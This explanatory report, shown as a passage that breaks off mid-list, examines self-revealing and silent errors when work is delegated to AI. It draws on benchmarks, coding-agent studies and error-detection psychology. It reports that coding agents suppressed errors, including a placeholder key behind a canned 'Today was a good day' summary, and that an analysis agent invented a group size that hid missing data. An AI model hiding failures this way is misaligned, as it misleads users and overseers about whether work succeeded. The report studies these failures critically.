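# Self-revealing and silent errors in deciding what to delegate to AI

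## What makes an error reveal itself

Some errors an AI system makes produce a signal while the work is going on, while others look like correct work until somebody checks. The difference matters for delegation, in which an AI system carries out a task but a person stays responsible for the result.

Suppose an analyst asks an AI model for a script that combines two household surveys, and then for a chart. The script stops with an error message that a column called "income_2023" does not exist. The analyst pastes the message back and gets a corrected script, which takes a minute. The chart then correctly shows that 41 percent of households rent their homes, but the source line under it lists the wrong one of the two surveys. The chart goes into a slide deck and then a board paper, and ordinary use of the chart would not reveal the mistake.

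The missing column is a self-revealing error, meaning that it produces a signal in the normal course of work, without anyone deliberately checking for it. The wrong credit is a silent error. It produces no such signal, so people find it only through a deliberate check or its later consequences. Both terms describe a property of the error in its setting, whereas "undetected" means that nobody has noticed the error yet. For example, a self-revealing error goes undetected if an analyst dismisses a warning that 300 rows failed to match. An analyst can also detect a silent error by looking the figure up in both surveys.

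Papers on AI agents, which are models that take a series of actions through tools such as a database or a booking service, make the same distinction under other names. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately made such tools fail. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters each gave the agent an error message, and Kraishan calls these failures loud. In the quiet failure, the tool returned a successful reply with altered content, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses "silent API failure" for a well-formed reply from an outside program that carries the web's status code for success but contains a wrong number.

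Older work on dependable computing uses some of these words differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides failures into signaled and unsignaled, according to whether the system warns its user. It uses "silent failure" only for a machine that delivers no output at all, which is easy to notice if someone is waiting for the output. It also counts an error as detected once an error message indicates its presence, even if no one reads the message.

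### What a signal needs

An error produces a signal only if the output is compared with a reference, which is anything that can show the output is wrong. The comparison has to happen without anyone asking for it, and a person or program has to receive the result.

The analyst's script happened to meet all of these conditions because of how programs run. The computer had the table's list of columns to check the name against, it had to look up the name to run the script, and the error message appeared on the screen of someone waiting for the script to finish. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that running code immediately exposes any methods and software libraries an AI model has invented, which he calls "a powerful form of fact checking for free". An invented fact in prose gets no such check. Willison adds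 that code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, because the computer checks whether names exist, not whether the code does what the programmer wanted.

In software testing, an oracle is a means of telling correct behavior from incorrect behavior. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways to automate oracles. Crashes and error messages serve as an implicit oracle, which works for almost every program without a specification of what the program is for, according to the lecture notes *The Test Oracle Problem*. Detecting subtler errors requires knowledge of the particular task. Barr and colleagues observe that where nobody has automated that knowledge, a human has to decide whether the behavior is correct. Sometimes even the human has no correct answer to compare against. The psychologist James Reason, whose book *A Life in Error* is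 reviewed in Darby's *Error Messages* (2014), thought that wrong plans are much harder to detect than slips in carrying out a right one, because the ideal plan is not always obvious.

People can also miss an error when a reference is in plain view, because no one compares the output with it. How to Speak Data's newsletter article *Hallucinations in AI Analytics* describes a dashboard about workers and retirees that one of four experienced chart designers built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A large headline figure gave the peak surplus of workers over retirees and dated it to 2008. The four discussed the dashboard on their show, and all of them admired it. On a call afterwards, someone asked whether it might contain errors, and a quick check showed that the surplus for 2008 should have been 2.4 million. The article's author, one of the four, noticed only while writing it that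 the peak was actually in 2001, at 5.1 million, which was visible from the gap between the two lines on the same chart. The headline figures were fixed text in the page's code, so redrawing the chart didn't test them, and the error remained in every new version.

A comparison can fail to happen even when someone has set it up. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks of incidents in a personal-assistant agent that Wu built and runs, with about 40 scheduled jobs. The code for 67 of the system's automated checks was in a field with the wrong name. For months, the program that ran the checks found no code where it looked, executed an empty string for each check, and reported 67 passes.

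Wu's incidents also show how an error can stay silent when nobody sees the result of a comparison. One component could not find a file and switched to an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry. Whether such an error is self-revealing depends on whether reading the log is part of anybody's normal work, and in this case it evidently was not. In another incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the resulting error messages ended up in a store where a nightly job expected notes. The language model that summarized the notes turned the messages into an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered this to Wu as a routine digest. The digest hid an error that the original messages had shown clearly. Wu calls this pattern "fail-plausible".

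People reading the output as ordinary users discovered roughly 70 percent of Wu's silent failures, while the system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none. Those shares are weak evidence about the worth of tests in general, because Wu collected only incidents that the automated checks had already missed. They do suggest that once the tests have passed, someone who knows what the digest should look like can provide a working reference to check it against.

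### Silent to whom, and for how long

Silence is therefore a matter of degree. Suppose the analyst's script divides the number of renters by all households in the file, including those that skipped the question, and gets 33 percent instead of the correct 41. That looks fine to a novice, but a housing statistician who has known for years that the figure is about 40 percent will notice the problem without trying to check, because comparing the result with a remembered figure takes no effort. How to Speak Data describes a real case in which ChatGPT drew a line chart of monthly sales with the months in alphabetical order and numbered them 1 to 12 along the axis, which hid the wrong order. The author noticed only because the data were made up for the purpose and sales were supposed to rise.

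How the work is arranged matters as much as what the observer knows. Reliability Academy's *Hidden Failures in Maintenance* compares two pumps with the same defect. If a pump that runs alone breaks down, the flow stops and everybody knows. A broken standby pump can go unnoticed for a long time, until the main pump fails or a maintenance crew tries to start the standby.

Software errors depend on circumstances in a similar way. Teaching slides from George Mason University list four conditions for anyone to observe a failure. Execution must reach the faulty code, the fault must put the program into an incorrect state, that state must spread to the output, and the tester must look at the part of the output that is wrong. In *Faults, Errors, Failures*, Praphamontripong (2026) teaches the same model from Ammann and Offutt's software testing textbook. If the analyst's script has a bug in how it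 treats households with no recorded income, the bug has no effect while every household has a recorded income. With next year's data, it might stop the script, shift an average too slightly to show after rounding, or corrupt one row of a table when the analyst reads only the total.

Whether an error reveals itself also depends on the period considered. If a bookkeeping agent enters a December invoice under January, the books still balance and the error is silent for months. Over a whole year, the same error is close to self-revealing, because the year-end audit, though a deliberate check, happens whether or not anyone suspects a problem. In Wu's system, failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest case, the operating system was blocking backups to an external disk. It also blocked some of the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that Wu's procedure recorded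 as normal. Wu concludes that the length of a silence depends more on the distance between the failure and the nearest observer than on the complexity of the code. Twenty-two incidents on one machine, which Wu and an AI collaborator classified themselves, are thin support for a general rule, though the pumps fit the same pattern.

Calling an error silent is therefore incomplete unless it is clear who is working, what they normally look at, and over what period. Aircraft maintenance planners, for example, ask of each failure whether the operating crew would be likely to detect it "during normal duties", according to the industry guideline MSG-3 as quoted by ReliaSoft, a maker of reliability software.

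### Frequency, harm and reversibility

The same guideline has a separate question about whether the failure could affect safety, and Avižienis and colleagues likewise grade failures by their consequences independently of whether the system signals them. People can easily confuse these properties because the errors they worry about most tend to be bad in several ways at once.

How often an error occurs is a poor guide to whether it reveals itself. Invented methods stop the program, and Willison reports that they are a common complaint among programmers who try AI models. He also reports that mistakes which no compiler or interpreter catches "happen all the time".

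How easily an error is detected also doesn't determine how much harm it does. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) describes a typical outage in a large computer system. The operator decides within about three minutes that a restart is necessary, and the users are back at work after ninety minutes. Such an outage is obvious to everyone, but it is still a grave failure for a hospital that monitors patients by computer. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a program may overwrite an incorrect value before using it, in which case the error is both silent and harmless.

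Whether an error reveals itself is separate from whether people can undo it. Seth Godin, a writer on marketing, proposes in *Trusting AI*, on Seth's Blog, that it makes sense to trust AI output in tasks that are recoverable, where backtracking is easy, and in tasks that are verifiable, where a person can inspect the work before relying on it. If an agent emails the salary list to the whole company, people notice within minutes, but no one can take it back. The wrong source line is silent, yet one edit repairs it, at least until the board paper has gone out. The line is also verifiable, since anyone who opened the two surveys would find the error quickly, but nothing prompts people to open them.

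### Origins in safety equipment and fault-tolerant computers

Engineers encountered silent errors early, in equipment that sits idle most of the time. Reliabilityweb's *How would you describe the concept of hidden failure?* gives the example of a boiler that normally runs below 180 pounds per square inch and has a safety valve meant to open above 200. If the valve sticks shut, no one finds out as long as the pressure stays normal.

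Industry standards name both cases. A 2007 petroleum industry standard, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Revealed Failure*, uses "revealed" only for failures that the system itself detects as soon as they occur. A 2013 document of the International Organization for Standardization, quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Hidden Failure*, defines a hidden failure as one "not immediately evident to operations and maintenance personnel". It lists covert, dormant, unrevealed and undetected as synonyms, so an engineer's "undetected failure" is often what this report calls a silent error. A note to the definition adds that repair cannot begin until the failure is detected, and that the unknown time between failure and detection counts toward the time it takes to restore the equipment.

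Engineers look for hidden failures through scheduled inspections. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, Nowlan and Heap's 1978 report on the upkeep of complex equipment, recognizes only four types of scheduled maintenance task, one of which is inspecting an item for failures that have already happened without the operating crew knowing. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that these inspections must be repeated because the probability that an unrevealed dangerous failure is present keeps growing until a test reveals it and someone repairs it. Some failures escape testing too, because some equipment, such as a canister of explosion-suppressing powder, can't be tried out without using it up. *Unrevealed Failures of Safeguards Used in Process Hazard Analysis* (2018), a poster for a chemical engineers'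 congress, describes unrevealed failures as a common root cause in accident investigations.

Computer scientists tried to build machines that could not fail silently in the first place. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, defined a processor that halts in response to any internal failure before the effects become visible. No real processor behaves like that, but a year later Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, showed how to approximate one that withstands up to *k* component failures:

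- The same program runs on *k* + 1 processors, so that if no more than *k* fail, at least one copy is still correct.
- Another 2*k* + 1 processors each hold a copy of the stored data, so that a majority of these copies stays correct.
- Whenever the program writes a result, the storage processors compare the requests from all *k* + 1 copies. If the requests are identical, the write goes ahead.
- If one differs or is missing, the storage processors order the program to halt and set a variable called "failed", which every other processor can read.

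The copies are compared with one another at every write, and the other processors receive the result. The guarantee no longer holds if *k* + 1 components fail, and Schneider notes that no finite amount of hardware can remove that limit.

Gray applied the idea to software and called it "fail-fast". A fail-fast program routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and if it finds an error, it signals a failure and stops. Gray distinguishes reliability, which is not doing the wrong thing, from availability, which is doing the right thing in time. Stopping protects reliability but makes the program unavailable until a spare takes over.

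Both designs miss some errors. Schneider's processors all run the same program, so a bug leads every copy to write the same wrong number, and the comparison finds no disagreement. Avižienis and colleagues observe that faults with a common cause generally produce errors that the detection mechanism cannot tell apart. Gray's programs stop only for errors that a programmer thought to check for. A fail-fast version of the analyst's script could halt at a missing column, a negative income or a percentage above 100. It could halt at a correct figure credited to the wrong survey only if it had a record of which survey each figure came from and compared the source line with that record.

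## Which kinds of AI work fail visibly and which fail silently

Most kinds of AI work can fail either visibly or silently. A program can crash, or it can run and charge customers the wrong price. A Word document can fail to open after an edit, or it can open with one of the requested changes missing. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the output a machine or a person checks against a reference before anyone relies on it than to sort whole occupations into visible and silent ones. That share is large for code, because a computer checks part of every program each time the program runs, and close to zero for the source line under a chart.

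### Code

A mistake in code can come to light at several points, and each point has its own reference:

- **Syntax.** The reference is the grammar of the programming language. If a bracket is missing anywhere in a Python file, the program does not start, because Python reads through the whole file before it executes the first line.
- **Crash.** The reference is whatever the program needs while it runs, such as the column that the analyst's script could not find. The program stops only when it reaches the line that uses the missing item, so an invented function that a payroll program needs only in leap years could sit there for a long time.
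- **Failed test.** A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer that somebody wrote down in advance. Many teams set their tests to run whenever the code changes, which makes a failed test part of the normal course of work. If a programmer has to decide to run the tests, the same failure comes to light only through verification.
- **Wrong logic.** The program runs and passes its tests, and the only reference left is the user's intention, which the computer usually does not have.

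Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab ran into errors at several of these points when they built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools, in tests that ran up to November 2025. They worked by "vibe coding", describing the desired result to an AI tool without reading the code, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In one pattern, the code runs without errors but applies the wrong business rule. In their example, a shop wants to take 10 percent off the whole cart when an order exceeds $40, but the agent's code takes 10 percent off each item that costs more than $40.

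Both versions of the rule charge $45 for a single $50 item, so a test with that cart would pass. For a $50 item and two $15 items, the correct total is $72 and the agent's total is $75. A customer would have to know the rule and do the arithmetic to find the $3 overcharge.

DAPLab also found that coding agents repeatedly suppressed errors, which made failures less visible. One example is a journal app with a button that produces an AI summary of the day's entry. In one case, the request to the AI service failed, and the code recorded the error in the developer console, a panel that ordinary users never open. The screen kept showing "Generating…", so a user would suspect a problem after a minute or two. In another case, the agent had put a placeholder where the access key for the AI service belonged, so every request failed and the app displayed a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good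 day". A user who had had a good day would take this for a real summary.

Other failures stay silent until circumstances change. If an agent copies connection code into two functions instead of sharing it, the app works until the access token changes and somebody updates only one copy. Security errors may give the user no sign of a problem. DAPLab describes an assistant that answers ordinary users from a private codebase meant for administrators, and the answer would look helpful to those users.

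DAPLab's examples show that an agent can remove the sign of an error without fixing it. But the laboratory overstates the contrast when it concludes that bugs in traditional software are visible while those in vibe-coded software are silent. Human programmers also write silent bugs, such as wrong pricing rules, and some of DAPLab's own examples are obvious on the screen, such as a calendar that lists all its days in one vertical column. DAPLab gives no count of silent and visible failures, and its researchers could record only the failures they noticed.

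### Data analysis

Most data analysis by AI runs as code, so it can crash in the same ways as other code. But tests are harder to write for it than for a shop's discount calculation, because an analyst runs an analysis to find a number that nobody knows yet.

Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute in Canada, built a system of AI agents to answer questions about Airbnb listings in New York City. They deliberately chose very simple data, a single flat table. One agent planned the work, another queried the database and a third ran the statistics. When a user asked whether mean prices differed significantly between boroughs, the system consistently fetched each borough's mean and standard deviation but not its number of listings. It then ran a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, with an invented group size of 5, the number of boroughs.

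In a common form of the test, the difference between two means *m* is divided by a measure of its uncertainty, which depends on the standard deviations *s* and the group sizes *n*:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Suppose two boroughs have mean prices of $200 and $150, and each has 5,000 listings with a standard deviation of $150. Then *t* is about 17, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. If the calculation uses a group size of 5 instead, *t* is about 0.5, which doesn't look odd on the page either, and the analyst would report that the boroughs do not differ significantly.

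A statistical function that works from summary figures would normally stop with an error if it received no group size. The agent filled in a 5, which removed the only signal that the data were incomplete. Checking the mean prices alone would not have caught this either, since the means could be correct. Jackson and Khan therefore also have AI models judge whether the method was valid.

Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, measured visible and silent failures separately on astrophysics tasks. They gave three AI systems 14 computing tasks that required CAMB, a program for calculating properties of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Each system attempted each task ten times, for 420 runs in all. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Rawat and Flek counted a run's output as valid if it was a file of numbers of roughly the right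 length and range, whether or not the numbers were correct.

| System | Runs with valid output | Mean score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single attempt | 9% | about 0 |
| Agent with up to 50 rounds, no CAMB documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| The same agent with CAMB documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

The model alone produced no usable file in about 91 percent of runs, a failure nobody would mistake for a result. The agent without documentation produced valid output far more often, but in about 47 percent of its runs, roughly three quarters of those with valid output, it set up the calculation more or less correctly and computed the wrong numbers. A person who received only the finished files would have seen far fewer crashes than with the model alone, but far more wrong curves.

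A likely reason is that an error message gives an agent something to fix. An agent with 50 rounds can keep working until the messages stop, but errors that never produced a message remain. The work that reaches a person may then contain fewer errors but a larger share of silent ones.

Even with the documentation, the agent scored close to zero on two tasks. On one, most runs left out a single setting, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100,000. On the other, the agent correctly calculated a quantity that varies with angular scale but then averaged it into a single number. Rawat and Flek count both failures as silent because the code ran, though a cosmologist who looked at the graph's axis would probably notice the first.

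They also gave the agent four longer research tasks, with up to five attempts at each. In one, they asked it to estimate two quantities from observations of exploding stars, wording the request as a naive scientist might. The agent correctly estimated how much of the universe is dark energy, which the data can determine. It also reported a value for the Hubble constant, the universe's present rate of expansion, though the data cannot determine it without a separate measurement of distance. That value merely reflected the range of 50 to 90 that the agent had assumed at the start.

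Another task was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy. The five attempts gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly a thousand, and none came with a warning that its values were physically implausible. Someone who ran the task five times would immediately see that something was wrong, but someone who ran it once would get one figure and no warning. A fourth task, on galaxies that bend light, failed more visibly because four of the five attempts produced no usable output.

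The exact rates are weak evidence about current models. Jackson and Khan report that switching to a newer model, with no other changes to their Airbnb system, improved accuracy on every evaluation. Better models should make fewer such errors, but a t-test given the wrong group size will still run without an error message.

### Sourcing and attribution

Sourcing errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. If an AI model cites a paper that does not exist, anyone who tries to open it finds nothing. If the paper exists but does not contain the claim, the reader has to open it and look for the passage. A quotation credited to the wrong person goes unnoticed until somebody searches for the words.

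The wrong source line under the analyst's chart is even harder to catch, because the figure is right. A reader might notice a misquoted number if it conflicts with what they know, but very few readers remember which of two surveys a correct number came from.

Errors in the link between a claim and its evidence can have grave results. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

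*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account of how an analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified signals intelligence, and it got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI rewrite its answer in the usual format of an intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources, quoted in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), said the intelligence report "almost started a war".

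The second use of AI, to format the analysis, may have mattered as much as the first. Some readers would treat an answer with caution if they could see it came from a chatbot. In Schuler's account, the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The formatting could have done harm without changing any of the claims, because it removed a reason to check them.

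The episode also shows that whether people discover a silent error can depend heavily on what they are about to do with it. Officials went back to the evidence after the report had circulated, when the military was close to boarding a foreign ship. If the same false claim had been in a background briefing that called for no action, it might have stayed in the files.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, the Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. We can't estimate from a single near miss how often such errors occur. Silent errors become news when somebody catches them or when they end badly, so any collection of cases like this omits the ones that nobody catches.

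### Document editing

When an agent edits a file, the same mistake can cause either a visible or a silent failure. A Word document is a compressed package of smaller files that refer to one another. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of how well agents edit Word documents, describes agents that unpacked the document, changed its contents directly and repacked it. This can break the references inside the package even when the edit looks correct. Word may then reject the file, which the user will almost certainly notice, or it may open the file and discard the changes without a message.

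Some errors occur even when the agent uses Word's own programming interface. One agent that was supposed to make a plain scatter chart used the code 74, which adds connecting lines, instead of −4169. Both codes are valid, so no error message appears, but anyone who looks at the chart can see the lines.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), all at Microsoft, measured this kind of damage across a much wider range of work in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They built a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, with 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, including Python code, accounting, crystallography, recipes and sheet music. Each environment has a real document from the internet, five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks do not require.

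To measure damage without writing a correct answer for every task, the researchers used edits that can be reversed:

1. The model receives the document and an instruction. In one accounting environment, the task is to split the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organization, into separate files by category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives the result and the reverse instruction, which in this case is to merge the files back into one ledger in order of date.
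3. A program compares the returned document with the original and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. A model that made no errors would return the original content exactly.
4. The returned document becomes the starting point for the next pair of edits. Ten pairs make 20 interactions.

The score after *k* interactions is RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ), which compares *ŝ*, the version that comes back after *k*/2 round trips, with the original document *s* as the reference. Ordinary work has no such reference, because people rarely ask for an edit just to have it undone.

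The comparison works differently in each domain. For a recipe, the program separates the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which count for 40, 40 and 20 percent of the score. Writing 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score severely.

Laban and colleagues ran 19 models. The table gives the results for six of them, with scores as percentages. A critical failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

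| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost an average of 25 percent over 20 interactions, and all 19 models lost about 50 percent on average. Python was the only domain where most models kept a score of at least 98 percent, the study's threshold for being ready for delegated work. Seventeen of the 19 models met it there. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met it in 11 of the 52 domains.

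The 25 percent is a loss in a similarity score, not the share of words that were wrong. Critical failures accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss, and between them the models often returned a document almost intact. Someone who spot-checked a few of the 20 edits could therefore easily have checked only good ones. Stronger models had critical failures later and less often, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

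A short trial is also a poor guide to longer work. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were about 16 points apart after 20. Scores were also lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing unneeded documents from its input raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. In relays of 100 interactions, the losses slowed but never stopped, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60. In a small additional experiment with images, final scores were much lower than for text, reaching no more than about 30.

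The researchers describe the corruption as silent, but their experiment had no human readers, so they did not measure whether people would notice it. Some of their results do make it plausible that people would miss it. Weaker models mainly lost content, while the strongest models mainly altered content that was still there, and a ledger with a wrong amount still looks complete, unlike one with a missing page. The researchers also tried general-purpose ways of comparing documents, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, and these captured at most a quarter of the variation in the detailed scores. However, a single failure often lowered the score by 10 to 30 points, and a bookkeeper who knew the accounts might well notice damage on that scale.

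Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a deliberate stress test of long tasks with little human intervention. It reports a loss of roughly 19 to 34 percent for strong models and an average loss of less than 1 percent for Python. The researchers note that the benchmark measures whether content survives, not whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user. They add that commercial systems can reduce the damage through verification steps, specialized tools and human oversight.

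Those objections are fair. Few people would ask for 20 large edits in a row without looking at the document, and the simple set of tools the researchers tested is not a good stand-in for a commercial product. But Microsoft gives no figures for how much a commercial system would reduce the losses.

The results also describe models from March 2026 and earlier. OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 on the benchmark in the 16 months between the GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 versions in the study, so the 25 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for newer models. On a different benchmark, *DocOps* (2026), the later GPT-5.5 passed 72.5 percent of tasks at the easiest level and 23.7 percent at the hardest, on average across several sets of tools. *DocOps* counts completed tasks, while DELEGATE-52 counts surviving content, so comparing their scores cannot show whether the corruption has shrunk. The *DocOps*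 results suggest that GPT-5.5 still had trouble with long sequences of edits that depend on one another.

### Automatic checks or more training?

The results for Python might be explained by the automatic checks that code gets and a recipe or an earnings statement does not. But the models might also be better at code because AI companies train them more heavily on it.

The two explanations are partly about different things, since a check affects whether people see a model's errors, while training affects how often the model makes them. DELEGATE-52 measured how much content the models damaged, so its Python score shows that errors were rare but doesn't measure how visible they were.

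The set-up of the experiment also counts against the first explanation. In the main runs the models had no tools. They wrote out the edited files directly, and nothing ran the Python code between edits, so no crash or error message could have helped a model correct itself. Almost all of the models still preserved Python files nearly perfectly.

Automatic checks during training might explain why models make fewer errors in code. Developers can have a model write many programs, run them automatically and reward the ones that work. Laban and colleagues connect their results with earlier findings that models do best in domains where such automatic rewards are possible. Being able to run code would then make errors rarer, by giving developers an automatic training signal, and also make some of the remaining errors visible when a user runs the program. This explanation conflicts with the one based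 on heavy training on code only if that training happened for unrelated reasons, such as the amount of code on the internet.

The form of the documents may also matter. Models did better on repetitive, highly structured documents, such as chess games and descriptions of molecules, than on documents with a rich vocabulary and little repetition. Some of Python's advantage could therefore come from how repetitive and structured Python files are, rather than from the models' training or the available checks.

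The astrophysics experiment gives better evidence that a check affects how visible errors are. GPT-4o-mini evidently had too little training on CAMB to use it correctly without help, which explains why it failed so often but not why most of its failures were visible. They were visible because code that misuses a program often does not run. When the agent had more rounds to get its code running, a larger share of its failures were wrong results in valid files, as one would expect if the check catches only certain kinds of error.

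In DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models' final scores fell by an average of 6 points, and GPT 5.4's fell from 71.5 to 68.3. GPT 5.4 used code for less than half of its edits and otherwise mostly wrote the files out directly, and no program flagged changes to an ingredient or an amount. The comparison therefore shows that these tools did not help, but not what effect a real check on the document would have.

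One experiment that could separate the explanations would compare models' errors in an obscure programming language with a strict compiler and in a common type of document with no automatic check, such as a recipe. If training determines how often errors occur and checks determine how visible they are, models should make many errors in the obscure language, most of which the compiler would catch, and fewer in the recipes, almost all of them silent. The researchers would have to record how each error was found, because an overall accuracy score would mix the two effects.

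An easier experiment could use the public DELEGATE-52 materials. Many of the 52 document types have software that rejects malformed files. Beancount, an accounting format used in some of the editing tasks, comes with a program that reports unbalanced transactions. Researchers could run such programs on the damaged documents and record how much of the damage triggers an error. The Beancount program would report an amount changed on one side of a transaction, but it would miss an expense moved to the wrong category because the transaction would still balance.

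Laban and colleagues propose using their domains as training environments, with rewards for following the instruction and preserving the content. This could also test the training explanation. If a model trained this way on recipes became as reliable as it is in Python, without any check while it works, then training alone would be enough to make errors rare. Any errors left in its recipes would still be silent. Python's high score is therefore a good reason to expect few errors when these models edit Python files, but it doesn't show that a user would notice the errors they do make.

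## How people notice their own errors

Whether a user notices an error depends partly on the kind of error and partly on who did the work. Psychologists studied both factors long before AI agents existed, mostly by recording how people catch their own errors.

Reason and the psychologist Donald Norman developed a common classification of errors by the stage at which something goes wrong. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, as when an analyst means to type 41 percent and types 14. In a lapse, the person forgets a step, such as adding the source line under a chart. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong. The figure of 33 percent for renters is a mistake if the analyst believed households that skipped the question belonged in the total.

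People can notice a slip by comparing what they did with what they meant to do. That comparison doesn't reveal a mistake, as Blavier, Rouy and colleagues explain in *Prospective issues for error detection* (2005), because the action matches the intention and the intention itself is wrong. The analyst with 33 percent needs a reference outside their own plan, such as a published figure or a colleague who knows the survey. Lapses are hard to notice because a forgotten step leaves no action that could look wrong.

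### Errors that people catch while working

Much of the later research builds on an experiment by Allwood (1984), which Alexander (1998) describes in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*. Sixteen people solved two statistics problems while thinking aloud, so Allwood could tell when they noticed an error. They noticed 69 percent of their errors overall. They noticed 87 percent of execution errors, such as miscalculations, which correspond to slips, and 52 percent of errors in choosing a solution method, which correspond to mistakes.

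Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, gives 83 and 48 percent for the same experiment. Alexander's figures fit the overall 69 percent slightly better, but the two percentages are 35 points apart in both sources.

Panko also reports that the participants noticed none of their skipped steps, which made up 9 percent of the 327 errors. Skipped steps therefore rose to 29 percent of the errors left in the finished solutions, while execution errors fell from about 60 percent to 29 percent. The mix of errors in the astrophysics agent's files probably shifted in a similar way.

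Allwood distinguished several ways in which people noticed errors. They caught 64 percent of the execution errors, but only 23 percent of the solution-method errors, by suddenly recognizing a particular error. They found another 22 percent of the execution errors and 26 percent of the solution-method errors because a result looked odd. When they checked their work without suspecting an error, they found only 2 percent of the execution errors and 5 percent of the solution-method errors. They may have checked too rarely, or they may have already noticed the easier errors by the time they checked.

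*Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982) found that people most often noticed their own errors because a number looked far too large or too small. Participants noticed 25 of 56 errors, and instructions to check each step after finishing it eliminated nine. When a wrong method produces an ordinary-looking number, as in the Airbnb example, people can't notice the error from the size of the result.

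Rizzo and colleagues (1987), whose results Alexander also reproduces, asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved problems with a database. The participants made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097, or 86 percent. Rizzo and colleagues also separated two types of mistake. In a rule-based mistake, someone applies a familiar rule where it does not fit. Alexander's example is an airline captain who waited for the automatic callouts at 30 and 20 feet before raising the aircraft's nose to land. The captain did not realize that there are no callouts if the aircraft descends too quickly, and the landing was very hard. In a knowledge-based mistake, someone has no rule to apply and works out a solution from an incomplete understanding of the situation.

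The table shows, for each type of error, the percentage that people noticed in each way. In one condition, the difficulty of the task varied from session to session. In the other, people looked for a different item each time but always in the same record. Not all rows add up to 100 in Alexander's account.

| Condition and type of error | Sudden recognition | Something looked odd | Check without suspicion | Not noticed |
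|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying difficulty: slips and lapses | 72 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Varying difficulty: rule-based mistakes | 42 | 35 | 9 | 14 |
| Varying difficulty: knowledge-based mistakes | 15 | 57 | 10 | 18 |
| Same record: slips and lapses | 82 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Same record: rule-based mistakes | 82 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Same record: knowledge-based mistakes | 29 | 37 | 2 | 32 |

In these results, knowledge-based mistakes escaped notice much more often than other errors in only one of the two conditions. In the other, where the difficulty varied, people missed about the same share of every error type, between 14 and 18 percent. They recognized most slips and lapses suddenly, but noticed most knowledge-based mistakes only because something looked odd. To notice such a mistake, people seem to depend heavily on seeing a result that looks wrong. A database search that returns the wrong item may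 provide such a result more readily than a statistical formula does.

### Four ways to catch an everyday error

Laboratory tasks cover a narrow range of errors, so Sellen (1990) asked 75 people to report every error they made during the day and how they noticed it. Alexander gives the shares, and the examples below are from Blavier and colleagues:

- **The action itself (11.2 percent).** A typist can know that a finger has hit the wrong key without looking at the screen.
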